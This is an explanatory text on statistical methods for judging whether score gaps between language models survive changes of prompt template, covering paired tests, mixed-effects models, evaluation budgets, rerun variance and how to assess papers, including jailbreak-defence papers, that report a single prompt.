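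| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 71 | 68 | 74 | 66 | 70 | 73 | 64 | 70 | 69.5 |
| System B | 67 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 63 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 66.75 |
| Gap | +4 | −1 | +6 | −1 | +7 | +3 | −2 | +6 | +2.75 |

Template 5 has the largest gap of the eight, and B leads under three of the others.

### The paired test

To find out whether A is better across templates, we can treat the eight gaps as the data:

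1. Run both systems on the same questions under each of $P$ templates.
2. Subtract B's score from A's under each template to get the gaps $d_1, \dots, d_P$.
3. Compute the mean gap $\bar{d}$ and the standard deviation $s_d$ of the gaps.
4. Divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{P}$ to get the standard error of the mean gap.

In symbols,

$$s_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P-1}\sum_{p=1}^{P}(d_p - \bar{d})^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{P}}.$$

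The denominator is $P - 1$ instead of $P$ because we are now using the eight templates to estimate the variation in a larger set.

In the example, the mean gap is 2.75 points, the standard deviation is 3.6 and the standard error is 1.28. With only eight templates, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 (from the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval is about −0.3 to 5.8 points. System A may well be better on average, but these results are also compatible with no difference. The mean gap lies just outside the interval the paper would have reported.

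Subtracting one system's score from the other's under each template removes the shared prompt effect, leaving only the prompt-by-system interaction and noise as sources of variation. If A and B had each used a different set of eight templates, the standard error would have been 1.46. Pairing reduces it only modestly here because the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.25 across templates.

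The interval should also be for the gap, because two systems' separate intervals can overlap even when the gap between them is clear. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, make the same argument about leaderboards based on human preferences, because a ranking depends only on the differences between models.

### Which templates the sample represents

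The paired test generalizes from eight templates to a larger set, ideally all the templates that a competent evaluator might have used. Nobody has a list of these or knows how often evaluators use each one, so nobody can sample them at random.

In practice, researchers construct a substitute set of prompts. They can generate templates from a grammar of formats or have a language model write paraphrases, and the gap between two systems may vary a lot over the templates but hardly at all over the paraphrases. Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the set becomes the key challenge once an evaluation uses many prompts.

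A single template can greatly change how much of the variance in scores is due to the prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing tested three models on MMLU with four templates, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. The prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before giving one. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

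Messing excluded the fifth template because it didn't require the same form of answer, which is a good reason. But a careless evaluator could easily have used it, so whether prompts matter on this benchmark depends on how careful we assume evaluators to be.

The estimate of variation also depends on how many templates are tested and how they differ. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from the strategies in common use: a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates the use of retrieved documents. Three families give a very uncertain estimate of variation, and these three also differ in how much reasoning they allow. If four of eight templates use a colon, the other four use a hyphen, and the separator causes most of the effect, the sample is closer to two templates than eight, and a standard error that treats all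 eight as independent is too small.

The best available approach is to write down a rule for producing templates before seeing any scores, and to exclude a template only for reasons that don't depend on its results. The interval then applies to the templates the rule would produce, and readers can judge whether those templates resemble the prompts they care about.

### What the interval leaves out

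All eight templates in the example use the same 1,000 questions. If these questions happen to suit A, all eight gaps will be too large, and the variation between them won't reveal it. The interval from −0.3 to 5.8 therefore leaves out part of the uncertainty.

To see how much, let $d_{pq}$ be 1 if only A answers question $q$ correctly under template $p$, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. We can split it into

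$$d_{pq} = \delta + a_p + b_q + c_{pq}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average gap over all templates and questions of interest, $a_p$ is the template's effect on the gap, $b_q$ is the question's effect, and $c_{pq}$ is whatever is specific to that combination, including random changes between runs. With $P$ templates and $Q$ questions, the variance of the mean gap is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{PQ}.$$

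The first term shrinks only with more templates, the second only with more questions, and the third with more of either. The paired test's standard error includes the first and third terms but not the second.

A researcher who has kept the individual answers can estimate the missing part by averaging each question's difference over the eight templates, taking the standard deviation of those 1,000 averages, and dividing it by $\sqrt{1000}$. Adding the square of this to the square of the paired test's standard error gives nearly the right total variance. The sum counts the third term twice, so it slightly overstates the uncertainty.

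The example doesn't include individual answers, so suppose that exactly one of the two systems is right on a quarter of the questions under a typical template, and that half of the resulting variance is the same under every template. The questions then add a standard error of 1.1 points, which raises the total from 1.28 to 1.7 and widens the interval to about −0.8 to 6.3.

#### Claims about these eight templates

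A researcher could also make the narrower claim that A is better on average over these eight templates. The questions are then the only source of error. Under the same assumptions, the standard error is 1.2 and the interval is 0.4 to 5.1, which excludes zero. So A is significantly better over these eight templates, but the difference is not significant over templates like them. Both statements are correct, and a paper should specify which one it is making.

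*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws the same distinction for questions. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In an analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and questions

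The table uses the variance formula and the assumptions above to compare ways of allocating 8,000 answers per system.

| Templates | Questions | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 100 | 3.6 |

Using one template for all 8,000 questions is about as bad as using 80 templates for 100 questions, and more misleading, because the usual standard error would be below 1 point and would not reflect variation between templates.

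*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows this failure with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses. Messing had judge models score the responses and computed ordinary 95% intervals using one judge and one judging prompt. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because each interval had narrowed around the result for one judge and prompt.

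The best way to divide the budget depends on where the variation comes from. On MMLU, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so Messing's procedure added questions first. After using all 200 questions in the set, it spent the rest of the budget on more templates, which roughly halved the error compared with using a single template. On a safety benchmark, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge model for 43.8%, so adding judges was the better use of the budget.

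Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, suggests that the software around a model can matter as much as a template. It treats each harness, the program that supplies an agent's system message and tools, as a prompt variant. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models use the same single harness, this interaction gives the gap between them a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 3.5$, or about 5 points. The leaderboard's own intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none were separated once Messing allowed for variation across questions and harnesses.

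### How many prompts are enough

To bring the paired test's standard error down to a target value, we need

$$P = \left(\frac{s_d}{\text{target}}\right)^2$$

templates. In the example, a target of 1 point requires $3.6^2$, or about 13.

The number of prompts needed depends on how much the gap varies, not how much either score does. For Qwen and Gemma on MMLU, the gap had a standard deviation of 6.6 points over the 30 delimiters that Su and colleagues tried, so reaching the same target would take about 44 delimiters. The 30 they used give a standard error of 1.2 points, which is small enough to support Qwen's average lead of 6.4 points across delimiters of this kind.

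Thirteen is also only a rough estimate, because a standard deviation estimated from eight gaps is imprecise. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 7.4 points, which would require between 6 and 54 templates. It makes sense to start with a few templates, recalculate how many are needed, and add more if necessary. The researcher should fix the target precision in advance, since someone who keeps adding templates until the result is significant will eventually get a significant result even if there is no real difference.

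A standard error of 1 point doesn't guarantee that a study will detect the gap. If the true average gap is 2.75 points and the standard deviation is 3.6, a study needs about 16 templates for an 80% chance of a significant result, even before allowing for the choice of questions. Adding templates also doesn't reduce the 1.1-point error that comes from using only 1,000 questions, so the total standard error in the example can't fall to 1 point.

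### Mixed-effects models

The paired test works well for two systems with a complete table of results. Evaluations may also compare more systems, have missing results, or use grouped questions, such as several about the same passage. A mixed-effects model handles all of these. It treats a factor as fixed if we care about the particular values in the study, and as random if those values are a sample from a larger set.

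Here the systems are fixed, and the templates and questions are random. In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the programming language R, the model is

```
score ~ system + (1|template) + (1|question)
      + (1|system:template) + (1|system:question)
      + (1|template:question)
```

The software estimates a separate variance for each term in brackets. The `template` and `question` terms describe how hard each template or question is across all systems, so they cancel when we compare systems on the same templates and questions. The error of the gap comes mainly from `system:template`, which is the prompt-by-system interaction, and `system:question`, which is the corresponding interaction with questions.

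If the researcher leaves out `system:template`, the researcher is assuming that the gap is the same under every template, and the standard error will usually be too small even though the data include several templates. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a related mistake with grouped questions. A term for the group alone isn't enough, because only a term for each question within its group accounts for the fact that all the language models answered the same question.

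The residual of a statistical model includes any effect the model omits, but it is easy to misread as random noise between runs. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits a model with separate effects for brand, language, provider and prompt, but no interactions. It warns that the residual therefore includes interactions and "should not be described as pure repeat noise." In such a model, any advantage a template gives one system over another would be part of the residual.

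A generalized linear mixed model is better suited to answers that are either right or wrong, because it models the probability of a correct answer and keeps it between 0 and 1. NIST found that these models often measured uncertainty more precisely than simple averages, though they require more assumptions about the data. They can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests, had an average accuracy of about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the language models were fairly consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied from one question to another. They were less consistent on individual questions when judging whether arguments were valid.

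A more elaborate model can't make up for having too few templates. With only three or four, the software may estimate the `system:template` variance as zero by chance, and the gap will then look more certain than it is. For two systems and a complete table, the simple paired calculation gives the same mean gap as the model and is easier for readers to check.

### Estimating 100 templates from a few answers

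Scoring a system under 100 templates would normally take 100 full runs. Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate all 100 scores from a small fraction of the answers. It uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who answered different questions.

1. Spread the evaluations evenly. Choose a template that has had the fewest so far, and give it one of the questions that has come up least often.
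2. Fit a model in which each template $i$ has a value $\theta_i$ for how much it helps, and each question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

3. Use the fitted model to predict the result for every combination that wasn't tested.
4. Estimate each template's score by adding its observed correct answers to its predicted ones and dividing by the number of questions.

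For example, a template with $\theta = 1$ has a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

The smallest budget in the study was 200 evaluations, or two per template on MMLU. Averaging two answers can only give a score of 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval does better because it uses other templates' results on the same questions to adjust for whether a template received easy or hard ones. A more advanced version also uses the text of each template, so that similar templates get similar values.

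To measure the error, Polo and colleagues sorted the true and estimated scores separately and averaged the differences between scores of the same rank. Their experiment with 100 judging prompts used about 2% of the 80,500 possible evaluations. Average errors for the four models ranged from 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points with the version that uses the templates' text, and from 1.7 to 3.1 with the basic version. Simply averaging the available answers gave errors of 6.5 to 7.7 points.

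On MMLU, they report accurate estimates using only as many evaluations as two ordinary runs under a single template. The median was the easiest to estimate and often needed only 200 evaluations. The 5th and 95th percentiles needed more, so the method is least reliable for unusually good and bad templates. Its advantage over simple averaging also shrank when they reduced the number of templates to 20.

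An error of just over 1 point is small enough to describe a spread of 10 points, but could be too large to confirm or rule out a 2-point gap between systems. The basic model also assumes that a helpful template helps on every question, and has no term for templates that help on some and hurt on others. The 100 estimated scores are not independent, because each is estimated partly from the data for the others, so putting them straight into the paired test would give the wrong standard error.

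If we only need the average gap, a simpler way to save money is to sample prompts and questions together, as Perlitz and colleagues (2023) suggested in work that Polo and colleagues summarize. We could divide 1,000 questions among 100 templates, ten each, and give both systems the same combinations. Under the example's assumptions, the standard error of the mean gap would be 1.6 points, slightly better than the 1.7 points from eight full runs, at an eighth of the cost. But with only ten questions per template, we would learn almost nothing about the gap under any one of them.

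### Why small samples can't identify the best template

*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (June 2026) shows that a small sample of questions gives little information about individual templates. The study ranked 20 prompts for each of three small models on GSM8K and MMLU, and compared the rankings from five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 questions.

With 50 questions, the average correlation between two samples' rankings of the prompts ranged from 0.28 to 0.76, depending on the model and benchmark. With 200, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. The overall order of the prompts was therefore fairly repeatable, but even with 200 questions, two samples agreed on the best prompt in at most 30% of comparisons, and they never agreed on it for Mistral 7B on MMLU.

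The paper attributes part of this variability to random seeds, but the seeds only determined which questions went into each sample. The models used greedy decoding, so the instability mostly reflects the choice of questions. Every prompt in a comparison received the same questions, so the ranking of the prompts can't have changed just because some samples were harder overall. Different prompts must have done better on different questions.

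The paper also concludes that rankings are more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but its results support this only for Qwen 2.5 7B. For the other two models, the correlations were higher on GSM8K at every sample size.

As a remedy, the study penalizes prompts whose scores vary between samples. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the penalty raised accuracy on new samples in six, lowered it in four and made no difference in eight, which isn't strong evidence that it helps. When comparing two systems, averaging scores over the templates avoids having to identify the best template.

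### Separating prompts from reruns

If a system samples its answers at random and a researcher runs each template only once, the measured variation between templates includes sampling randomness. The interval for the mean gap is still valid because it accounts for both sources of variation. But the researcher can't conclude that the templates caused all the variation.

Repeating some of the runs separates the variation due to templates from the variation due to reruns. Suppose the gap in the example has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeated runs of the same template. Reruns then contribute a variance of 2.25, about 17% of the total of 13.1. The standard deviation due to the templates is $\sqrt{13.1 - 2.25}$, or 3.3 points.

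Extra runs lower the standard error more if they use new templates. Running each of the eight templates twice would lower the paired test's standard error from 1.28 to 1.22, whereas running 16 templates once each would lower it to 0.90. This is because new templates average out the variation between templates as well as the variation between runs, while reruns average out only the latter.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the benefit of reruns on a programming benchmark. Depending on the model, between 59% and 95% of the variance in results came from stable differences between questions, which reruns can't reduce. Even unlimited reruns would therefore lower the standard error of a score by at most 23% for the least consistent model and about 3% for the most consistent.

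*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes even less to reruns, 0.6% of the variance when it compared models and 1.2% when it compared reasoning strategies. These figures include only shifts that affect a whole run. Random changes in individual answers would be part of the roughly one quarter of the variance that remained unexplained, so the true effect of reruns is probably larger than 1%.

Studies that report prompt sensitivity don't always measure it separately from run-to-run variation. *Brittlebench* (2026) assumes that run-to-run variation is negligible under nearly deterministic decoding, so it describes its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures run-to-run variation with ten random seeds under one prompt, then prompt sensitivity with 30 wordings at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). If a model refuses so often that fewer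 than two valid responses remain, the study records the variation as undefined instead of zero, because zero would make a model that always refused look perfectly stable.

#### Refusals that change without a change in wording

Refusals can vary between runs even with greedy decoding. In *The Instability of Safety* (2026, first released in December 2025), Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen kept the template fixed and used five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

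Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across all 20 settings. The table shows the percentage of requests that changed label between seeds at a single temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 |

At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text under all five seeds for only 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. Larsen suggests that small rounding differences in the hardware's calculations caused the variation.

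Some of the label changes came from the judge. Among the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses, the judge gave mixed labels to nine. For Llama, it did so for only one of 643 such requests. When partial compliance was counted as refusal, the average share of requests with changed labels across all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

As with accuracy scores, these changes largely cancel out in the overall rate. Even if a quarter of the 876 requests each had an independent 50% chance of refusal, the model's refusal rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between runs. This variation would be too small to explain a gap of several points between two models, but one run would not reliably show which requests a model fails on.

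Larsen estimates how many runs such a list needs by checking how often fewer runs give the same label as the majority of all five. For Llama, one run agreed with the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Three runs at temperature 1 agreed 94.8% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples are part of the five runs they are compared with.

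Such changes also make it harder to interpret studies of rewording, such as Heverin's, that don't repeat the unchanged requests. To measure the effect of wording, a study has to run each version several times and check whether answers differ more often between two wordings than between two runs of the same wording, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with judging prompts.

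## Judging a paper that reports only one prompt

Most readers can't run the tests described so far, because they have only one score per system, from one prompt, and can't see the individual answers. They can still check whether the prompt is likely to have favoured one system, and work out how much the score gap between systems would have to vary across prompts to make the reported difference unconvincing.

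In a hypothetical paper on a defence against jailbreaks, the attack success rate on 150 harmful requests, measured under one prompt, is 40% without the defence and 25% with it.

### Questions to ask, in order

#### Is the full prompt printed?

The reader needs the instruction, any few-shot examples, the system message, the chat template and, if a model graded the responses, the judge's prompt. Without these, the reader can't tell whether the two systems received the same text. If the paper comes with code, the code is often a better source than the paper because it preserves the exact spaces and line breaks.

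Safety researchers sometimes have a good reason to withhold part of a prompt, such as a working jailbreak. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends giving sensitive details to an independent third party and including a statement from that party in the report.

#### Was the prompt written or tuned for one system?

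A prompt that researchers developed while testing their own method tends to suit that method, so a prompt taken unchanged from an established benchmark or a rival's paper is less suspect.

If the researchers did tune the prompt, the reader should check which questions they used to tune it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another, and calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result.

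A prompt tuned only on the new method will suit that method even on questions that weren't used for tuning, so the reader should also check whether the paper put similar effort into tuning the baseline's prompt.

#### Did every system get its native chat template?

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend always using the appropriate chat template for instruction-tuned models. The main danger for a comparison is treating the two sides differently. If a defence consists of a system message and the undefended model has none, the gap between them combines the effect of the defence's wording with the effect of having any system message. In Beyer and colleagues' case study, removing the system message lowered an attack's success rate by 30 points. A fairer baseline would have a neutral system message in the same place.

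#### How many outputs could not be parsed?

The paper should report how often the parser found no answer for each system, because unequal failure rates can create a gap in scores. Suppose a new method scores 70% and its baseline 65%, and the parser found no answer in 2% of the method's outputs and 8% of the baseline's. If the unparsed outputs are right as often as the rest, counting them raises the scores to 71.4% and 70.7%, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to less than 1. If all the baseline's unparsed outputs are right and all the method's are wrong, the baseline leads by 3 points.

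In a safety paper, the corresponding check is whether people reviewed the judge's verdicts. A defence can change a model's responses so much that they no longer resemble those the judge was built for, so Beyer and colleagues propose that every paper on a new attack or defence include a small human check of, for instance, 100 examples.

#### Does the baseline match published scores on the same questions?

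If a baseline scores far below its published result, the prompt may have been unsuitable, as in the mathematics papers whose untrained models started well below their scores elsewhere. A faulty parser or a short output limit could also lower the score, so a low baseline is a reason to look further but doesn't identify the cause.

Two papers that name the same benchmark may have used different questions. Beyer and colleagues found jailbreak papers that tested as few as 40 or 50 requests from a larger set, and many papers document their selection poorly or not at all. They calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from 41.7% to 58.3%. If another paper had reported 50% for the undefended model on a different 150 requests, the 40% in the example would not clearly conflict with it.

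#### Does the gap recur on several benchmarks with different templates?

An advantage that depends on one prompt should be less likely to appear under others. The table shows three gaps, in percentage points, from the standardized evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The first two models were trained from R1-Distill 1.5B and are compared with it. The third is compared with the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B.

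| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.7 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +3.1 |
| Open Reasoner-Zero 7B | +7.4 | +8.4 | +6.7 | +6.8 | −3.3 | +8.9 |

DeepScaleR's gain recurs on most of the benchmarks, but Open-RS1's gain recurs on none. Open Reasoner-Zero trails by 3.3 points on Minerva, although the paper describes its lead as large on all six benchmarks.

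All six are mathematics tests that one group ran in one set-up, so they vary the questions much more than the prompt. A reader worried about prompts learns more from the results in a second group's set-up, where DeepScaleR's gain held up but the gains claimed for Open-RS did not.

### What reporting guidance asks for

Several guides ask for the information needed to answer these questions. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), written for researchers in public administration, requires the full prompt wording and templates, probably in an appendix. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep complete logs, prompt templates and scoring settings, and to record each prompt change, the reason for it and its effect. It also advises comparing early results with published scores and investigating large differences, because a misconfigured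 chat template can be hard to detect from total scores.

The network's guidance requires the same scoring for every system but not always the same prompt. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a model's score on a prompt that works badly for it is weak evidence of its ability.

In their checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an example question and response, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results from alternative testing conditions. The last item comes closest to a request for a second prompt. In January 2026, NIST opened a broader draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, to public comment, with a section on analysing and reporting results.

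The guidance fits the defence paper less well because the network excludes safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusal, and the standard by McCaslin and colleagues concerns dangerous capabilities. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out principles meant to apply beyond automated evaluations. Beyer and colleagues want conferences to require safety papers to follow reporting rules, and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them.

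A paper can print its whole prompt and still leave open what would have happened under another one.

### How much variation would erase the gap

In the defence example, the standard error from the choice of requests is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{150} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{150}} \approx 0.053,$$

or 5.3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 15-point drop is therefore about 4.5 to 25.5 points.

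To extend the claim to other prompts, the reader has to add a second source of error. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the gap over prompts, which the paper can't reveal because it tested only one. If the published prompt is a random draw from the prompts that researchers might have used, the total standard error in points is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{5.3^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The table shows the result for four assumed values.

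| Assumed standard deviation of the gap over prompts | Total standard error | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 4.5 to 25.5 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 3.0 to 27.0 |
| 5.5 | 7.7 | 0.0 to 30.0 |
| 8 | 9.6 | −3.9 to 33.9 |

With a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval still excludes zero, and with 8 it doesn't. For a gap $d$ with sampling error SE, the break-even value is

$$\sigma^{*} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{1.96}\right)^2 - \text{SE}^2}.$$

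Here it is $\sqrt{7.65^2 - 5.34^2}$, or about 5.5 points. The reader then only has to judge whether the variation between prompts is likely to be above or below 5.5 points. If the expression under the root is negative, the gap wasn't significant even under the published prompt.

The standard error of 5.3 points is probably too high, because it treats the two runs as if they had used different requests. If the defence stopped some attacks and never let a new one through, the paired standard error would be only 2.9 points and the break-even value would be 7.1. Even with unlimited requests, the break-even value would be no higher than 7.7, so a bigger dataset can't rule out prompt format as the explanation for a 15-point gap if the standard deviation is 8.

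The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the prompt for its result. If the researchers published the largest drop from ten prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was 3 points, the reader should expect a typical drop of about 10 points instead of the published 15.

### Choosing a plausible value

The value should come from a study that tested two systems with the same prompts, on a similar task and with similar changes to the prompt. If the study gives both scores for each prompt, the reader can calculate the standard deviation of the gap as in the paired test.

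Few studies of defences allow this. A rough estimate is possible from Wang, Yang and colleagues, who compared two defensive system messages, each with and without three harmless examples. With only two conditions, the standard deviation is the change in the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$. For the five model settings, this gives 0.1, 2.6, 4.4, 6.6 and 15.4 points. The median is just below the break-even value of 5.5, but two of the five are above it.

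These estimates are very imprecise, and adding examples changes a prompt more than rewording a sentence does. Still, they make both 3 and 8 reasonable assumptions. On this evidence, the defence paper's result is promising but might not hold with a different prompt. A reader could justify a value nearer 3 if they knew that only punctuation would vary, or that the model's scores had been stable in similar tests.

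#### Why one system's spread is the wrong number

Published papers are much more likely to report how much a single system's score varies. In Beyer and colleagues' study, an attack's success rate on one undefended model ranged from 71% to 85% across five reasonable set-ups with a system message. Putting this 14-point range into the formula would be a mistake, and would make the defence paper look hopeless.

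But 14 points is the range of the five rates, and their standard deviation is only 5.4 points. Even the standard deviation includes the effects of changes to the attack and the model. It also includes any prompt effects that a defended model would share, and those effects cancel in the gap.

If the two systems' scores have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ over the same prompts, and a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of the gap is

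$$\sigma = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r\,s_A s_B}.$$

If the defended model's rate also had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the standard deviation of the gap would depend on the correlation between the two rates. It would be 2.4 points with a correlation of 0.9, and the defence paper's interval would exclude zero. With no correlation, it would be 7.6 points, and the interval would include zero. Readers can't tell which case applies from the single-system figure.

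The same limit applies to papers that report variation for each method separately. *PAFT* (2025), which compares ways of fine-tuning a model, reports the mean and standard deviation of each method's accuracy over test prompts, and the share of prompts on which accuracy exceeds a threshold. A reader can see from these figures which method is steadier, but not exactly how much the gap between two methods varies. The standard deviation of that gap can be anywhere from the difference between the two methods' standard deviations to their sum.

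### What a table with several templates can show

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several ways of training models to depend less on the prompt. They trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, each with 5 to 15 templates that changed the wording, the structure or the order of the options. They scored the written answers with Rouge-L, which measures how closely a text matches the reference answer.

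The ordinary method trains on one template per dataset. The one-at-a-time method uses many templates but puts only one in each batch of training examples. The table gives the one-at-a-time score minus the ordinary score, on a scale where a perfect match is 100.

| Model | Average over templates | Each method's best template | Each method's worst template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +4.9 | +3.0 | +14.1 |
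| Llama 3.2 1B | +5.5 | +0.5 | +15.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.9 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.6 | −0.7 | −2.6 |

The best and worst templates can differ between the two methods, so these columns don't show the gap under any shared template, but they do set limits on it. On Llama 3.2 1B, the other method scored at least its own worst result on the templates where single-template training did worst, so it led there by at least 15.3 points. On the templates where single-template training did best, the other method scored at most its own best result, so it led by at most 0.5 points.

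A paper that used only one template for each test set could therefore have reported a gain of more than 15 points or almost none, depending on the templates. The average of 5.5 is a better summary than either. The table also supports the claim that training on varied templates helps this model mainly when the prompt is bad.

By the same reasoning, single-template training on Llama 3.1 8B led by at least 2.6 points under some templates, although it trailed by 0.6 points on average. That average difference is so small that neither method is clearly better on this model.

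The table doesn't give paired scores for each template, so a reader can't calculate the standard deviation of the gap or apply the paired test. Some of the test sets are also small (56, 100 and 104 questions), so the worst of up to 15 scores will partly reflect bad luck.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also scored the models by probability ranking. By that measure, the lead on Llama 3.2 1B under each method's worst template was 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The two measures have different scales, but the contrast suggests that much of the 15-point benefit came from writing answers in the expected form. They prefer Rouge-L because ranking can hide large changes in what a model writes. That is a good reason if users will read the model's text, but the ranking deserves more weight if the question is whether the model can pick the right option.

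### When to blame the prompt

Dismissing every result from a single prompt would also be a mistake. An interval that includes zero is compatible with a useless defence but doesn't show that the defence is useless, and the best estimate is still a 15-point drop. If the defence had no effect on average and the gap had a standard deviation of 8 points over prompts, a drop of at least 15 would occur only about once in 17 papers. The risk of being misled by chance is greater if researchers publish the successes and discard the failures, but that is a reason for caution about the whole literature, not evidence about one prompt.

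Evidence that prompts matter in general doesn't show that the prompt caused a particular gap. Even among the older models that Sclar and colleagues compared on single tasks, changing the format clearly reversed which model was ahead only about 14% of the time.

A gap can also be misleading for reasons other than prompt format. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a defence trained against the GCG attack. It holds up fairly well against attacks that try to elicit the same opening words as GCG, but remains vulnerable to one that relies less on them. R2D2 therefore looks strong partly because the test attacks resemble the one it was trained on, and rewording the evaluator's template wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A gap could also come from unequal attack budgets or a judge that favours one model's style.

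The prompt becomes a more likely explanation when there is evidence that it affected the systems differently. Examples are a template tuned only on the new method, a baseline that scores much higher on the same questions in another paper, or many more unreadable outputs from one system. The strongest evidence is a rerun in which both systems get a new prompt, everything else stays the same, and the gap shrinks. If only the baseline gets a better prompt, a smaller gap is weaker evidence, because the other system might have improved as well.

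The prompt is a less likely explanation when the template comes from a rival's paper or the baseline matches its best published score. Careful grading also makes it less likely, since Hua and colleagues found that scores varied much less between templates when a judge model graded the answers. These facts don't rule out a prompt effect, but someone who still blames the prompt should be able to say how it favoured the winner.

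A result is more convincing if it holds under different prompts. Suppose the defence paper found the same 15-point drop on four benchmarks, each with 150 requests. If each benchmark had its own independently written template, the variation between prompts would partly average out, and the break-even value would rise from 5.5 to 14.3 points. If all four used the same template and it favoured the defence equally each time, the value would rise only to 7.2. With a shared template, the true value probably lies between 7.2 and 14.3, because a template's effect can differ between benchmarks.

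A very large gap can be convincing even without repetition. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets can be enough when an effect is large, and cite a study that found very high attack success with 50 requests. If an attack raised the success rate from 5% to 95% on 50 requests, the break-even value would be about 46 points, three times the largest of the five estimates from the defence study. A reader who had checked the judge's verdicts could accept that the attack works, even from a paper that tried only one prompt.
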